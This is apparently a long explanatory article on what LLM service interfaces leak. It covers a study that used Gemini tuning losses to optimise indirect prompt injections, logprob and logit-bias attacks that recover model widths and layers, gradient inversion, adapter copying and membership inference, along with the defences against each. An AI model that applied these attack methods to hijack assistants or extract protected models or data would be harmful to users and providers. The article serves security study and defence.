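A real attacker would also know less than the researchers did. Each search used the same system prompt, user question and document as the final test. Someone who plants text on a web page has to guess what the user will ask about it, and the study didn't test whether an injection built for one question works with another. The study measured only what Gemini wrote in reply. An email assistant that can send messages might be easier or harder to hijack, and a finished product may have protections that the model alone lacks.

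These limits affect the estimate of the attack's practical danger more than they affect the main finding. The search did better with real losses than with random numbers on both models, so the tuning service was leaking useful information.

### Google's own tests and its response

Google had earlier reported a much lower success rate for this kind of attack. According to Labunets and colleagues, Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 described an automated search that had internal access to the model and made 15 million queries, but got the model to disclose sensitive information in only 0 to 9% of attempts. They argue that their own results, with 90 queries per case, show that such searches are still a real threat.

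The two results differ less than they appear to. Each of the 90 "queries" per case was a tuning job with 1,000 texts, so the 40 cases involved 3.6 million trial texts per model. Google also sought a single text that would work across many situations, which is much harder than finding a separate one for each case. It aimed to extract sensitive information, while many of the PurpleLlama cases required only a wrong answer.

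In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI research division, presented a white paper on defending Gemini against indirect prompt injections. Its security team considers manual searches for weaknesses too slow, so Google continually runs automated attacks against past, current and upcoming versions of Gemini. It adapts the attacks to the model's defences and uses the results to make the models more resistant. Google also argues that no single defence is enough.

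Google's tests measure how well a model resists hostile text, whatever its source, while the tuning study measured how much the reported losses help an attacker write that text. Making the model more resistant should lower the success rate of every injection, including those built with leaked losses, but it doesn't stop the leak. Google's staff can read the losses directly from the model, so in principle they can test against an attacker with better information than the tuning service provided. The two sets of results use different test cases, so they can't show whether newer Gemini models would withstand the 2025 attack.

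According to Android Authority, a Google spokesperson said in March 2025 that defending Gemini from such attacks had long been a priority, and mentioned existing protections and internal testing. The statement, Google's first public comment on the study, did not discuss the tuning service. The researchers had reported the problem to Google in November 2024, and Google restricted the service's settings a few days after the statement.

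No one appears to have published an independent replication of the study or an extension to newer models. Li and colleagues' 2026 survey treats information leaks from the tuning interface as a separate category of attack, with this study as the example. The study's researchers had started trying the method on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, but OpenAI raised its minimum learning rate around January 2025, during those tests, and the paper gives no success rates for them. The original service no longer has any models to tune, so a new test would have to use a different service and a much newer model.

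## The earlier restriction of token probabilities

Providers had already faced the same dispute over ordinary requests, which involve no training. Several let customers see the probability the model assigned to each token of its reply. Developers built products on these probabilities, but in 2024 two research groups used them to work out facts about closed models that the providers had kept secret. OpenAI and Google then restricted their interfaces, and some of their newest models return no probabilities.

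### Top-k logprobs and logit bias

At each position in its reply, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

The sum at the bottom runs over the whole vocabulary, which for GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens. Some companies, such as Cohere, have returned all the logprobs, but a service can also return only the top-k logprobs, those of the k most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI allows a k of up to 20, according to *Create chat completion*, a reference page for its programming interface. For a token outside the top 20, the interface returns the placeholder −9999.

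Logit bias raises or lowers the chance of chosen tokens. The customer picks a token and a number from −100 to 100, and the system adds the number to that token's logit before choosing the next token. Adding 1 multiplies the token's odds by about 2.7, so a probability of 20% becomes about 40%. A bias of −100 in effect bans the token, and a bias of 100 forces the model to use it.

Logprobs show a developer how sure the model was. Suppose a news site uses a model to sort headlines into sections. The model may answer "Sports" with a probability of 0.97, or with 0.51 when "Arts" has 0.46. Both answers read the same as text, but the logprobs let the site publish the first automatically and send the second to an editor. Google has also recommended logprobs for autocomplete and for evaluating systems that look up documents before they answer. Developers use logit bias to block unwanted words or keep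 a reply within a fixed format. Researchers have used it to imitate fine-tuning by shifting the model's scores.

### Recovering a model's last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that logprobs and logit bias together exposed one layer of a closed model. The last layer is a matrix, W, which turns the model's internal summary of the text so far into logits:

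logits = W × summary

The summary is a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width, or hidden dimension, and is much smaller than the vocabulary. The open-weight LLaMA models, for example, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Their 32,000 logits can't vary independently, because a few thousand numbers determine all of them.

If a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of 2, each prompt produces three logits, which can be plotted as a point in space. All the points lie on one flat plane, so anyone who plots enough of them can see that the width is 2. The same reasoning works in thousands of dimensions. The researchers collected the logits for random prompts until every new list was a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of lists they needed was the width. The position of the higher-dimensional "plane" also gave them W, up to an ambiguity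 explained below.

The method was first tested on six open-weight models whose widths could be checked, and its estimate was within 1 of the true width for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial services didn't return full lists of logits, but they let customers add a logit bias to chosen tokens. A large bias moved an unlikely token into the top five, which made its logprob visible. The customer knew the size of the bias and could subtract it. The researchers recovered the full list this way and, with OpenAI's permission, attacked five of its models.

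| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. According to a note to the results table, the researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, to protect the weights of the other three models. One sentence of the paper gives the impression that they extracted it from all five.

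The width is a clue to a model's total size, since wider models usually have more parameters. The researchers could recover W only up to an unknown h × h matrix, because many different versions of W, each with a matching change to the rest of the model, produce exactly the same outputs. For ada, that leaves about a million numbers undetermined. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement that narrows the ambiguity to a rotation or reflection, which removes roughly half of those unknowns. It also argues that the outputs can reveal a bottleneck just beneath the last layer, though only its dimension and not its weights.

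The attack does not reveal the other layers, which perform most of the model's computation. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to those layers and no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer. They considered the result important because no one had previously extracted any exact parameters from a deployed model of this kind.

### A second estimate and a use for auditors

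Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They used nearly 6,000 full outputs from a February 2024 version of gpt-3.5-turbo to estimate its width at about 4,096, at a cost of less than $1,000.

The width of 4,096 is partly a guess. The measurements gave a width between 4,600 and 4,650. The researchers treated this as an upper limit, because corrupted outputs can only make a model look wider than it is, and chose 4,096 because designers traditionally use powers of two. From the width they inferred that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, like most known models of that width. This inference is even less certain, and they acknowledge that the total could be much higher if the model used only some of its parameters for each token.

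Finlayson and colleagues thought providers should consider leaving this access open. The set of outputs a model can produce works as a signature, so customers could use it to check which model a company is serving. If the outputs change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A completely new signature suggests full retraining. An auditor could also catch a company selling someone else's open-weight model in breach of its licence, although slight fine-tuning would hide the match.

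Labunets and colleagues note other attacks that used the same data. Earlier researchers had used full outputs to reconstruct hidden prompts and train imitations of a model, and others had used logprobs to guide the search for adversarial prompts.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

In 2023, before either paper appeared, OpenAI stopped customers from combining two options in its interface, echo and logprobs. Echo returned the customer's prompt along with the reply, and adding logprobs gave the probability of every token in any text the customer supplied. Customers could still use each option separately.

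After Carlini and colleagues reported their attack privately, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. The researchers describe these changes as similar to the defences they propose, all of which have a cost:

- A provider could remove logit bias, which would stop the attack but also end its legitimate uses.
- It could replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens. Developers could still block words, but they could no longer make a word slightly more or less likely.
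- It could refuse requests that use logit bias and logprobs together. The attack would then cost about ten times as much.
- It could add noise to the logits, which would make them less accurate for everyone.
- It could limit how many biased requests customers make about one prompt. To stop an attacker from spreading requests over many accounts, it would have to pool records of all its customers' queries, which creates a privacy risk.

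The tenfold increase is a modest obstacle when the original attack cost $4. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the inefficiency of the remaining method, which they estimated would need 800,000 requests to recover one full output from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, compared with 20,000 when logprobs are available. But they argued this protection would weaken once someone had paid for the initial measurements and published them, because later users would need far fewer requests.

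Whether OpenAI's customers can now get logprobs depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support them, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove logprobs from their requests unless they set "reasoning effort", the amount of working-out a model does before answering, to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer the "none" setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Logprobs therefore seem to be available only on the less capable models, with reasoning switched off. OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models in November 2026 and did not mention logprobs in the announcement.

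These limits may have reasons besides secrecy. The same rule covers temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, and restricting it has little to do with hiding the model's width. Logprobs are also harder to interpret for a reasoning model. By the time it writes "Sports", it may have already decided on that answer in its hidden reasoning, so a probability near 1 would show little about how close the decision was.

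Google has changed access to logprobs several times. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on its developer forum, one developer reported reaching a daily limit on requests with logprobs after three calls. Another then found that several Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models rejected such requests altogether. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that logprobs were officially available on Vertex AI.

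Google later withdrew logprobs from its newer Gemini models. In the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug. Someone who appears to be Google staff replied that it was intended and applied to all 3.X models, but gave no reason. J_Kvt could still get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a developer in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, said they had stopped working on 2.5 as well.

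### What developers kept and lost

A list of the 20 most likely tokens is enough for many purposes. A developer can still see how confident the model was in its answer, compare a few likely labels and suggest the next few words in an autocomplete box. These uses depend on large probabilities, which a short list includes.

The restriction hurt developers more if they needed the probability of a particular text. With echo and logprobs together, they had been able to submit two versions of a sentence and see which one the model gave a higher probability, or score a reference answer that the model would not have generated. Top-k logprobs don't replace this, because a single token outside the list leaves the whole text without a score. Classification has the same problem when a label is too unlikely to make the list. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a thread on OpenAI's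 forum, a developer asked for the probabilities of a chosen set of labels. Another user guessed that OpenAI was withholding them to prevent model theft.

When a model returns no logprobs, the developer loses the confidence score too, but can estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If the true probability is 0.8, a hundred replies will usually give an estimate within about 8 percentage points, at a hundred times the price of a single reply. This method is nearly useless to an attacker, who would need millions of replies to measure the probability of a one-in-a-million answer.

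For classification, OpenAI now sells the Decisions API, which returns answers in a fixed format and takes up to 400 questions per request. It became generally available with GPT-6 Luna in October 2026. It could replace a classifier that only has to return a label, but developers who must decide which answers a person should check also need a measure of confidence.

Unstable access has itself been a burden on developers. *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* describes almost a year in which Gemini's logprobs came and went and the code for requesting them changed. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user found that GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced a server error when asked for more than one. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 could return 20 but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These are a few users' accounts, and the server errors look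 more like faults than policy, but a developer whose product depends on logprobs has to deal with either. Older models are only a temporary alternative, since OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

### The same quantity in another output

The restrictions made attacks through ordinary requests harder. According to Labunets and colleagues, an interface that returns few or no logprobs gives an attacker too little information to search effectively for adversarial prompts. They turned to the tuning service because its training loss approximated the missing logprobs.

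The fine-tuning loss was in one respect more useful to an attacker than top-k logprobs, because it covered answers too improbable to appear on a short list, much as OpenAI's echo and logprobs parameters once did. Google's developer API gave honest developers no confidence scores, but an attacker could still get the loss from Google's tuning service.

Carlini and colleagues had warned of this general problem a year earlier. They expected that other settings could leak the logits through a series of requests, and that hiding the logits completely might be difficult in the long run. A provider that wants to keep a quantity secret therefore has to check every output from which a customer could calculate it, including those that another team manages for a different purpose.

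How much a second output leaks still depends on its form. A tuning loss gives one number for one chosen answer, so measuring a model's width from it would be far slower than from a list of logprobs. Google's service now tunes Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the forum reply still holds, that model returns no logprobs in ordinary use, and the protection that withholding them was meant to provide would depend partly on what the tuning metrics reveal.

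## Gradients, adapter weights and the privacy of training data

The loss is a small part of what a provider's machines compute during a tuning job. They also compute a logprob for every token of the desired answer, and a gradient with one entry for every parameter being trained. Suppose a job trains a LoRA adapter on a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and an example's answer has 50 tokens. One step on that example produces one loss, 50 logprobs and a gradient with about 131,000 entries. Real adapters attach to dozens of matrices, so their gradients can have millions of entries.

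### What a gradient gives away

The model's last layer, the matrix W that turns its internal summary of the text into logits, shows how much a gradient can reveal. Let pᵢ be the probability the model gives to token i, and let yᵢ be 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. At a single position in the text, the gradient of the loss for row i of W is

gradient for row i = (pᵢ − yᵢ) × summary

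Every row of this gradient is a multiple of the same summary, and the model's probabilities determine the multiples. Someone with this gradient and the loss on a one-token answer could work out the summary and the probability of every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI shows at most 20 logprobs per position, so one such gradient would bypass that limit.

A LoRA gradient reveals less, because the adapter's matrix A reduces thousands of numbers to about 16 and the gradient sums the contributions of every token in the batch. But it still reflects the model's internal values far more closely than a loss does.

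OpenAI and Google Cloud keep gradients and adapter weights on their own machines, so gradient leakage isn't a risk of these services as they now work. It is a risk in designs that send someone else the gradients, or send adapter weights often enough for the recipient to reconstruct the gradients. Under the simplest update rule, two copies of an adapter saved one step apart differ by exactly the learning rate times the gradient. Adam, which most real systems use, makes the gradient harder to recover, and its first step reveals little more than the sign of each entry. A checkpoint saved after a whole epoch combines so many steps that separating them would be very hard.

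### How Tinker divides the work

Tinker, the service for tuning open-weight models, gives its customers much more control but still keeps the gradients on its servers. The customer's program sends a batch of examples to the central function, forward_backward, and the servers compute the loss and the gradient. According to Thinking Machines' *Loss functions in Tinker*, the function returns the logprob of each target token and the total loss. A second function, optim_step, applies the update using the learning rate and other Adam settings the customer chooses, and returns some metrics. Thinking Machines' *Parameters* lists the fields of each response, and none of them is for a gradient.

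Customers can even invent their own loss function without seeing a gradient. The server first returns the logprobs. The customer's computer calculates the loss from them, along with a slope for each token, which gives how fast the loss changes as that token's logprob changes. Suppose the loss is the sum of the squared logprobs, and two tokens have logprobs of −0.5 and −2. The loss is 4.25 and the slopes are −1 and −4. The customer sends back the slopes, and the server combines them with quantities that it never releases:

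gradient of the loss = sum over tokens of (slope for the token × gradient of the token's logprob)

The result is exactly the gradient of the customer's own loss, although only one number per token travels in each direction. The extra pass through the model takes 1.5 times the computation and up to three times as long.

This arrangement exposes little, because anyone can download Qwen3-8B, the example on Thinking Machines' reference page, and compute its logprobs or gradients themselves.

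If a provider offered Tinker's interface for a closed model, customers would regain much of the information that providers have been withdrawing. A customer who called forward_backward without optim_step would get exact logprobs from an unchanged model, with no need for a tiny learning rate. Tinker can also return the logprob of every token in a prompt, which OpenAI's customers could get until the company stopped them from combining echo and logprobs. Having a separate value for each token would remove the prompt-dependent error that Labunets and colleagues had to tolerate in Gemini's losses.

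Downloadable adapters would also leak information about the model. The dimensions of LoRA's matrices have to match those of the matrices they modify, so they would reveal the model's width, which OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish for GPT-3.5. Customers of a closed service would also gain little from downloading an adapter, because it is useless without its base model. Custom losses are harder to support while keeping the model secret. The provider would have to run the customer's loss function on its own machines or offer a fixed menu of training methods, as OpenAI does.

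### When the adapter is the secret

Sometimes the base model is public and the adapter is the valuable part. A software firm might have an adapter that is good at reading medical records and want to improve it on a hospital's data. The hospital doesn't want to show the firm its records, and the firm doesn't want the hospital to take the adapter.

*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined three designs for this situation, all of which protect the data. In SAP, the data owner runs the first layers of the model and passes on the results. PrivTuner runs the model on encrypted data. SecP-Tuning searches for better settings without computing gradients, and uses secure multi-party computation, in which two parties compute a result together while keeping their inputs hidden from each other. But during training, the data owner sees hidden representations (the model's internal numbers for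 its inputs) in SAP and logits in the other two.

The data owner can use these values to copy the adapter. It already has the public base model and knows the adapter's shape, so it can adjust an adapter of its own until both produce the same values on the same inputs. Xie and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large, a fairly small language model. They measured agreement, the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original gave the same label. A good classifier trained from scratch will also agree with the original most of the time, so they compared the copies with a local model that the data owner trained on its own examples. The table shows what the data owner could achieve from a single training step on 32 examples.

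| What the data owner saw | Agreement on SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | Agreement on RTE (does one text follow from another?) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (local model) | 88.1–90.6% | 72.0–72.4% |
| Hidden representations (SAP) | 99.2% | 93.0% |
| Logits (PrivTuner) | 93.2% | 66.7% |
| Logits, with extra sentences added (PrivTuner) | 97.8% | 87.8% |
| Logits (SecP-Tuning) | 91.0% | 69.1% |
| Logits, with extra sentences added (SecP-Tuning) | 94.3% | 82.9% |

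The local model already agreed with that adapter 90.6% of the time, so the leak raised agreement by only 8.6 points, to 99.2%. Accuracy is a better guide to what the data owner gained. On SST-2, the original adapter was right 90.4% of the time, the copy 90.6% and the local model 86.4%. On RTE, the figures were 76.8%, 74.8% and 65.1%, so the copy beat the local model by almost ten points.

Hidden representations leak more than logits mostly because they contain more numbers. RoBERTa-large has a width of 1,024, so 32 examples yield about 33,000 numbers even at the one position the classifier reads. For a two-way choice, the same examples yield only 64 logits, and on RTE a copy fitted to the logits alone did worse than the local model. The data owner can make up for this by adding 512 public sentences to its batch, which these designs allow. The resulting 1,100 or so logits are still far fewer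 than the adapter's parameters, but a copy can give the same answers without having the same parameters. Showing the values less often wouldn't do much to prevent copying either, because watching 100 steps instead of one raised agreement by at most 2.5 points.

These are small classification tasks, and an adapter that shapes long written answers might be harder to copy. The study also doesn't directly apply to hosted services, where customers train the adapter on their own data and have no reason to steal it.

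### Training without showing anything

VeilTune, the defence in the same paper, keeps every value that depends on the adapter hidden from the data owner. The two parties split each number into random-looking shares. To hide 42, for example, one party could hold 85 and the other 57. These add up to 142, and keeping only the last two digits gives 42. Neither share alone reveals anything about the hidden number. If the parties also hide 30 as 94 and 36, each can add its own two shares and keep the last two digits, giving 79 and 93. Those combine in the same way to give 72, the sum of 42 and 30. Addition therefore needs no communication, but multiplying or comparing hidden numbers requires the parties to exchange messages. VeilTune runs the whole training step this way, including the gradient and the update, and reveals the finished adapter only to the model owner.

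Protecting the training with VeilTune lowered accuracy slightly, from an average of 83.2% to 82.2% over four tasks, and the largest loss on any task was 1.7 points. Some of that loss comes from arithmetic errors that occasionally shift a hidden value by about four billion. Such an error would ruin the adapter, so the protocol discards any step with an extremely large gradient, without revealing to either party which steps it discarded. It discarded about 10% of steps on short film reviews and half of them on longer business reviews.

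The protocol requires an enormous amount of communication. Training on 32 short film-review sentences took 2.5 hours on a fast local network and required each party to exchange 3.9 terabytes. On a slower connection of the kind that might link two companies, it took almost 28 hours. The published figures for SecP-Tuning, 8.8 hours and 14.2 terabytes, are higher than the fast-network figures, but they come from different hardware. The protocol also assumes that both parties follow the rules and that a third party, which colludes with neither, supplies them with random numbers.

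Much of VeilTune's efficiency comes from using a public base model. The data owner can run the lower layers on its own computer, and multiplying hidden values by public weights needs no communication. A provider with a secret base model would lose both advantages, so VeilTune is not yet a practical replacement for a closed tuning service.

### Reconstructing text from gradients

The training data can also leak. In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. A hospital, for example, computes a gradient on its own records and sends only that gradient to a central server. Reconstructing the records from the gradient is called gradient inversion.

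Part of the training text can be easy to recover from gradients. A language model's first layer is a table with one row of numbers for each token. In the simplest case, a row affects the loss only if its token appears in the batch, so all the other rows have a gradient of zero. If a hospital trains on "patient tested positive for hepatitis", the rows with non-zero gradients show which words the sentence contains, but not their order.

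Organisations can stop this by freezing the table, so that it has no gradient to share. The attacker then has to search for the text by starting with made-up text, computing the gradient it would produce, and changing the text to bring that gradient closer to the real one. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, describe two obstacles that made earlier attempts unrealistic. Text is made of whole tokens, so a search that makes small adjustments tends to find the right words in the wrong order. Training also often uses dropout, which disturbs the gradient by switching off random parts of the network at each step.

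GRAB, a method by Feng and colleagues, alternates between two searches. One finds likely tokens and guesses which parts of the network dropout had switched off, and the other puts the tokens in order. In the best case, it recovered 92.9% of the training text, and it still worked with the embedding table frozen, dropout on and batches of up to 128 examples. The experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, which are much smaller than commercial chat models. However, Feng and colleagues think models that predict the next token, as chat models do, are easier to attack, because the model's predictions help to put the words in order.

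A hosted tuning service adds no risk of this kind because customers upload the training text themselves. If the service returned gradients, customers could reconstruct only their own files from them, but the secrecy of the base model would be at risk.

### Telling whether a record was in the training file

Membership inference requires much less information than a gradient. Suppose a clinic tunes a model on patients' letters, and an outsider wants to know whether a letter they have was in the training file. A low loss on the letter is weak evidence by itself, because a standard appointment reminder has a low loss whether or not the clinic used it. Comparing the tuned model's loss with the base model's works better. If the loss on the letter falls from 120 on the base model to 95 on the tuned model, while the loss on similar letters from elsewhere falls by only about 10, the letter was probably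 in the file.

Researchers usually score these attacks by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen record from the training file looks more like a member than a randomly chosen record from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For example, if the losses fall by 25 and 8 on two members and by 10 and 6 on two outsiders, the member shows the larger fall in three of the four member-outsider pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

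In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested a range of attacks on three open models tuned with LoRA. They trained the models for three epochs, stopping before they had badly overfitted. The results for Llama-2, the largest of the three, show how much the attacker's access matters.

| What the attacker used | News articles | Chat conversations | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss only | 0.648 | 0.530 | 0.600 |
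| Loss, compared with the base model | 0.705 | 0.583 | 0.609 |
| Probabilities of all tokens | 0.735 | 0.687 | 0.689 |
| Probabilities of all tokens, compared with the base model | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |

On the chat conversations, an attack using only the loss did hardly better than guessing. The highest AUC, 0.775, required both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Longer training made all the attacks stronger, and after ten epochs the best AUC was close to 1.

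Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *SOFT*, found larger leaks when training changed every parameter of the model. Some attacks reached an AUC of 0.9 on the open model Pythia-6.9B, and one reached 0.955 on Llama-3.2-3B. On the Llama model, ten attacks averaged 0.819 after full fine-tuning and 0.641 after LoRA. The test on computer code probably overstates the leak, because a classifier that used only the words, not the model, could tell training examples from other examples with an AUC of about 0.65. On the other datasets, that classifier did little better than chance.

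AUC is an average over all records, but an attacker may care more about being right about the records they flag as training data. The strongest attack on scientific papers identified 89% of members (records in the training data) while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. If 1,000 members were hidden among 100,000 candidates, the attack would flag about 890 members and 990 non-members, so more than half of the flagged records would be false positives.

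### What this means for hosted services

Ran and colleagues left closed models out of their experiments, noting that OpenAI's interface did not return the loss on a chosen input, which such attacks need. This is true of the interface for using someone else's tuned model. OpenAI's tuning service does return losses, but on the files a customer uploads for their own job. A stranger can't use it to measure the loss under the clinic's tuned model unless the clinic lets them train that model further.

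A customer can use a tuning job to get losses from the base model, and so could try membership inference on the data the provider used to train it. This threat seems weak for now. Before any fine-tuning, most of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried on Pythia performed close to chance, which they attribute to such models seeing each piece of text only about once. The leak from the tuning interface therefore seems to matter more for attacks on the base model's users than for the privacy of its training data.

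Customers put their training data at greatest risk when they publish the adapter trained on it. Ran and colleagues assumed that the attacker had downloaded both the adapter and its base model and could inspect everything inside them. Tinker's customers can download their adapters, so one who shares an adapter trained on private records gives strangers this access. Keeping the adapter on a provider's machines prevents strangers from getting it.

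Even then, the tuned model can repeat its training text word for word to users who see no metrics. Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, warn that fine-tuning increases this risk because the training files are usually small, valuable and private.

### The price of privacy

Differential privacy is the standard way to limit how much a model can reveal about any one record. It requires that adding or removing a single record barely change the outcome of training. For two files D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible outcomes O,

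P(outcome in O | D) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in O | D′) + δ

Here δ is a small allowance for failure, and ε, the privacy budget, sets the strength of the guarantee. With ε = 0.1, one record can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, leaving δ aside. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee. During training, the algorithm caps the size of each example's gradient to limit each record's influence, then adds random noise before updating the model.

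Ran and colleagues measured the effect on Llama-2. The first three columns of figures give the average loss per token on new examples, where lower is better.

| Privacy budget | News articles | Chat conversations | Medical exam questions | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.098 | 1.041 | 0.950 | 0.775 |
| ε = 10 | 1.223 | 1.080 | 1.090 | 0.539 |
| ε = 1 | 1.256 | 1.093 | 1.134 | 0.527 |
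| ε = 0.1 | 1.969 | 1.255 | 1.473 | 0.531 |

Even the weakest setting made the attacks little better than guessing, although it provides almost no formal guarantee. Stronger settings damaged the model further without making the tested attacks noticeably less successful. On the medical questions, the typical probability the model gave to a correct token fell from about 39% without protection to 34% at ε = 10 and 23% at ε = 0.1. A customer worried only about known attacks could choose a large ε with fairly little damage to the model, but a guarantee against future attacks requires a small ε, which does much more damage.

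Zhang and colleagues found a larger loss of performance from differential privacy. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The untuned Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of 13.19 on scientific papers. Differentially private training at ε = 1 lowered it only to 12.86, about a fifth of the improvement achieved with their own defence, which lowered it to 11.58. Private training took 67% longer than normal in this study and 7 to 31 times the normal time in Ran and colleagues' tests, so much of the extra time probably depends on the software.

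Zhang and colleagues' alternative finds the examples that the model has learned unusually well and replaces them with paraphrases during training. On Llama-3.2-3B, this lowered the attacks' average AUC from 0.819 to 0.540, and on scientific papers it raised perplexity by only 7% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. But it offers no formal guarantee, and an attacker who knew about the defence raised one attack's AUC from 0.568 to as much as 0.651. A paraphrased medical letter may also contain the original diagnosis. The main experiments used commercial models such as GPT-4 to write the paraphrases, so a clinic that did the same would be sending its private letters to another company.

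Some simpler measures also reduce leakage. Ran and colleagues found that heavy dropout lowered the best AUC by up to 0.154 with little effect on quality. Training adapters only on the model's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, lowered it from 0.765 to 0.601 on news articles. Tinker lets customers choose which kinds of layer to train, but OpenAI and Google Cloud do not. Their customers can still train for fewer epochs, and Google Cloud's customers can choose a smaller adapter, which also tended to leak less in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

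A provider could instead protect the training text when the model answers. One existing method combines the predictions of two models to suppress secrets that only one of them has seen. It takes the lower of the two probabilities for each token and scales the results to add up to 1. Segal and colleagues show how this can fail. If one model has memorised a token and gives it a probability of 0.91, with 0.01 for each of nine others, and the second model gives all ten tokens 0.1, the combined model still gives the memorised token 0.53. Dividing each model's probabilities by that model's typical probability before combining them lowers the figure to 0.15.

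Their own method adds a step that keeps only the most important changes from fine-tuning, those affecting 20 tokens out of a vocabulary of 32,000 in their tests, and uses the base model for the rest. They report strong protection against extraction with no observable loss of quality. A hosting provider already has the base model, but it would have to run several models to generate each token.

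## What developers use training metrics and settings for

After paying for a tuning job, developers can use loss curves and checkpoints to help judge whether the model learned anything and whether training went on too long. They then decide which settings to change for the next job. Recent experiments suggest that the learning rate alone can determine whether the tuned model is useful.

### Reading the curves

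If training loss falls steadily, the model is learning from the file. If it hardly moves, the learning rate may be too low, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends a higher learning rate multiplier for a model that doesn't seem to be converging. If the loss jumps about or climbs, the rate is probably too high. The finished model can be equally poor in both cases, so a developer who can't see the loss curve might not know whether to raise or lower the rate.

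A loss that levels off well above zero isn't necessarily a fault. OpenAI warns that inconsistent examples limit what a model can learn. If people agreed on only 70% of the snippets in a text-extraction task, the model probably won't do better than that. Suppose that for one kind of case, the people labelling the data chose label A 70% of the time and label B 30% of the time. The best a model can do on new cases is to give the labels those same probabilities, and its average loss is then

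−(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3) = 0.61

Further training can push the training loss below 0.61, but only by memorising individual examples.

Token accuracy is easier to understand than loss, but it can be misleading when much of each answer is fixed formatting. If 18 of an answer's 20 tokens are always the same, a model can get the other two wrong every time and still score 90%.

Validation loss shows whether what the model has learned carries over to new examples. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the guide for its Foundry platform, lists loss and token accuracy as the reported metrics for both training and validation data, with the validation figures calculated at the end of each epoch. If the training and validation results diverge, Microsoft suggests fewer epochs or a smaller learning-rate multiplier. Customers can also pause a job that is going badly, which saves a usable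 checkpoint once the model has been through safety tests.

### Choosing the best epoch

In this invented example, a company tunes a model for four epochs to answer customers' questions. The losses are averages per token, and the last column converts the validation loss into a typical probability.

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Typical probability of the correct token in new examples |
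|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.31 | 27.0% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 28.9% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.21 | 29.8% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 1.23 | 29.2% |

Training loss falls by 0.25 in every epoch after the first, while validation loss falls by 0.07, then by 0.03, and then rises by 0.02. The developer keeps the checkpoint from epoch three because in the fourth the model is mostly memorising its training file, which training loss alone would not show. The gap between the two losses is a less reliable guide than validation loss, because it more than doubles in epoch three, from 0.19 to 0.41, while the model is still getting better at new examples.

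A rise of 0.02 per token in validation loss adds up to 1 over a 50-token answer, which makes the desired answer about 2.7 times less probable. But a rise that small could also be due to chance, especially if there are few validation examples. Suppose the change in loss between the last two epochs has a standard deviation of 0.2 across examples. With 256 examples, the maximum for a validation file according to Google Cloud's *Tuning API* page, the average change has a standard error of about 0.013, so a rise of 0.02 is a reasonable hint of overfitting. With ten examples, the standard error is 0.063, and the rise is too small to distinguish from chance.

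Without the validation curve, the developer would see only a falling training loss and would probably choose epoch four. To choose better, they would have to test each checkpoint on held-out questions and grade the answers. With 200 questions and the three checkpoints OpenAI keeps, that means grading 600 answers.

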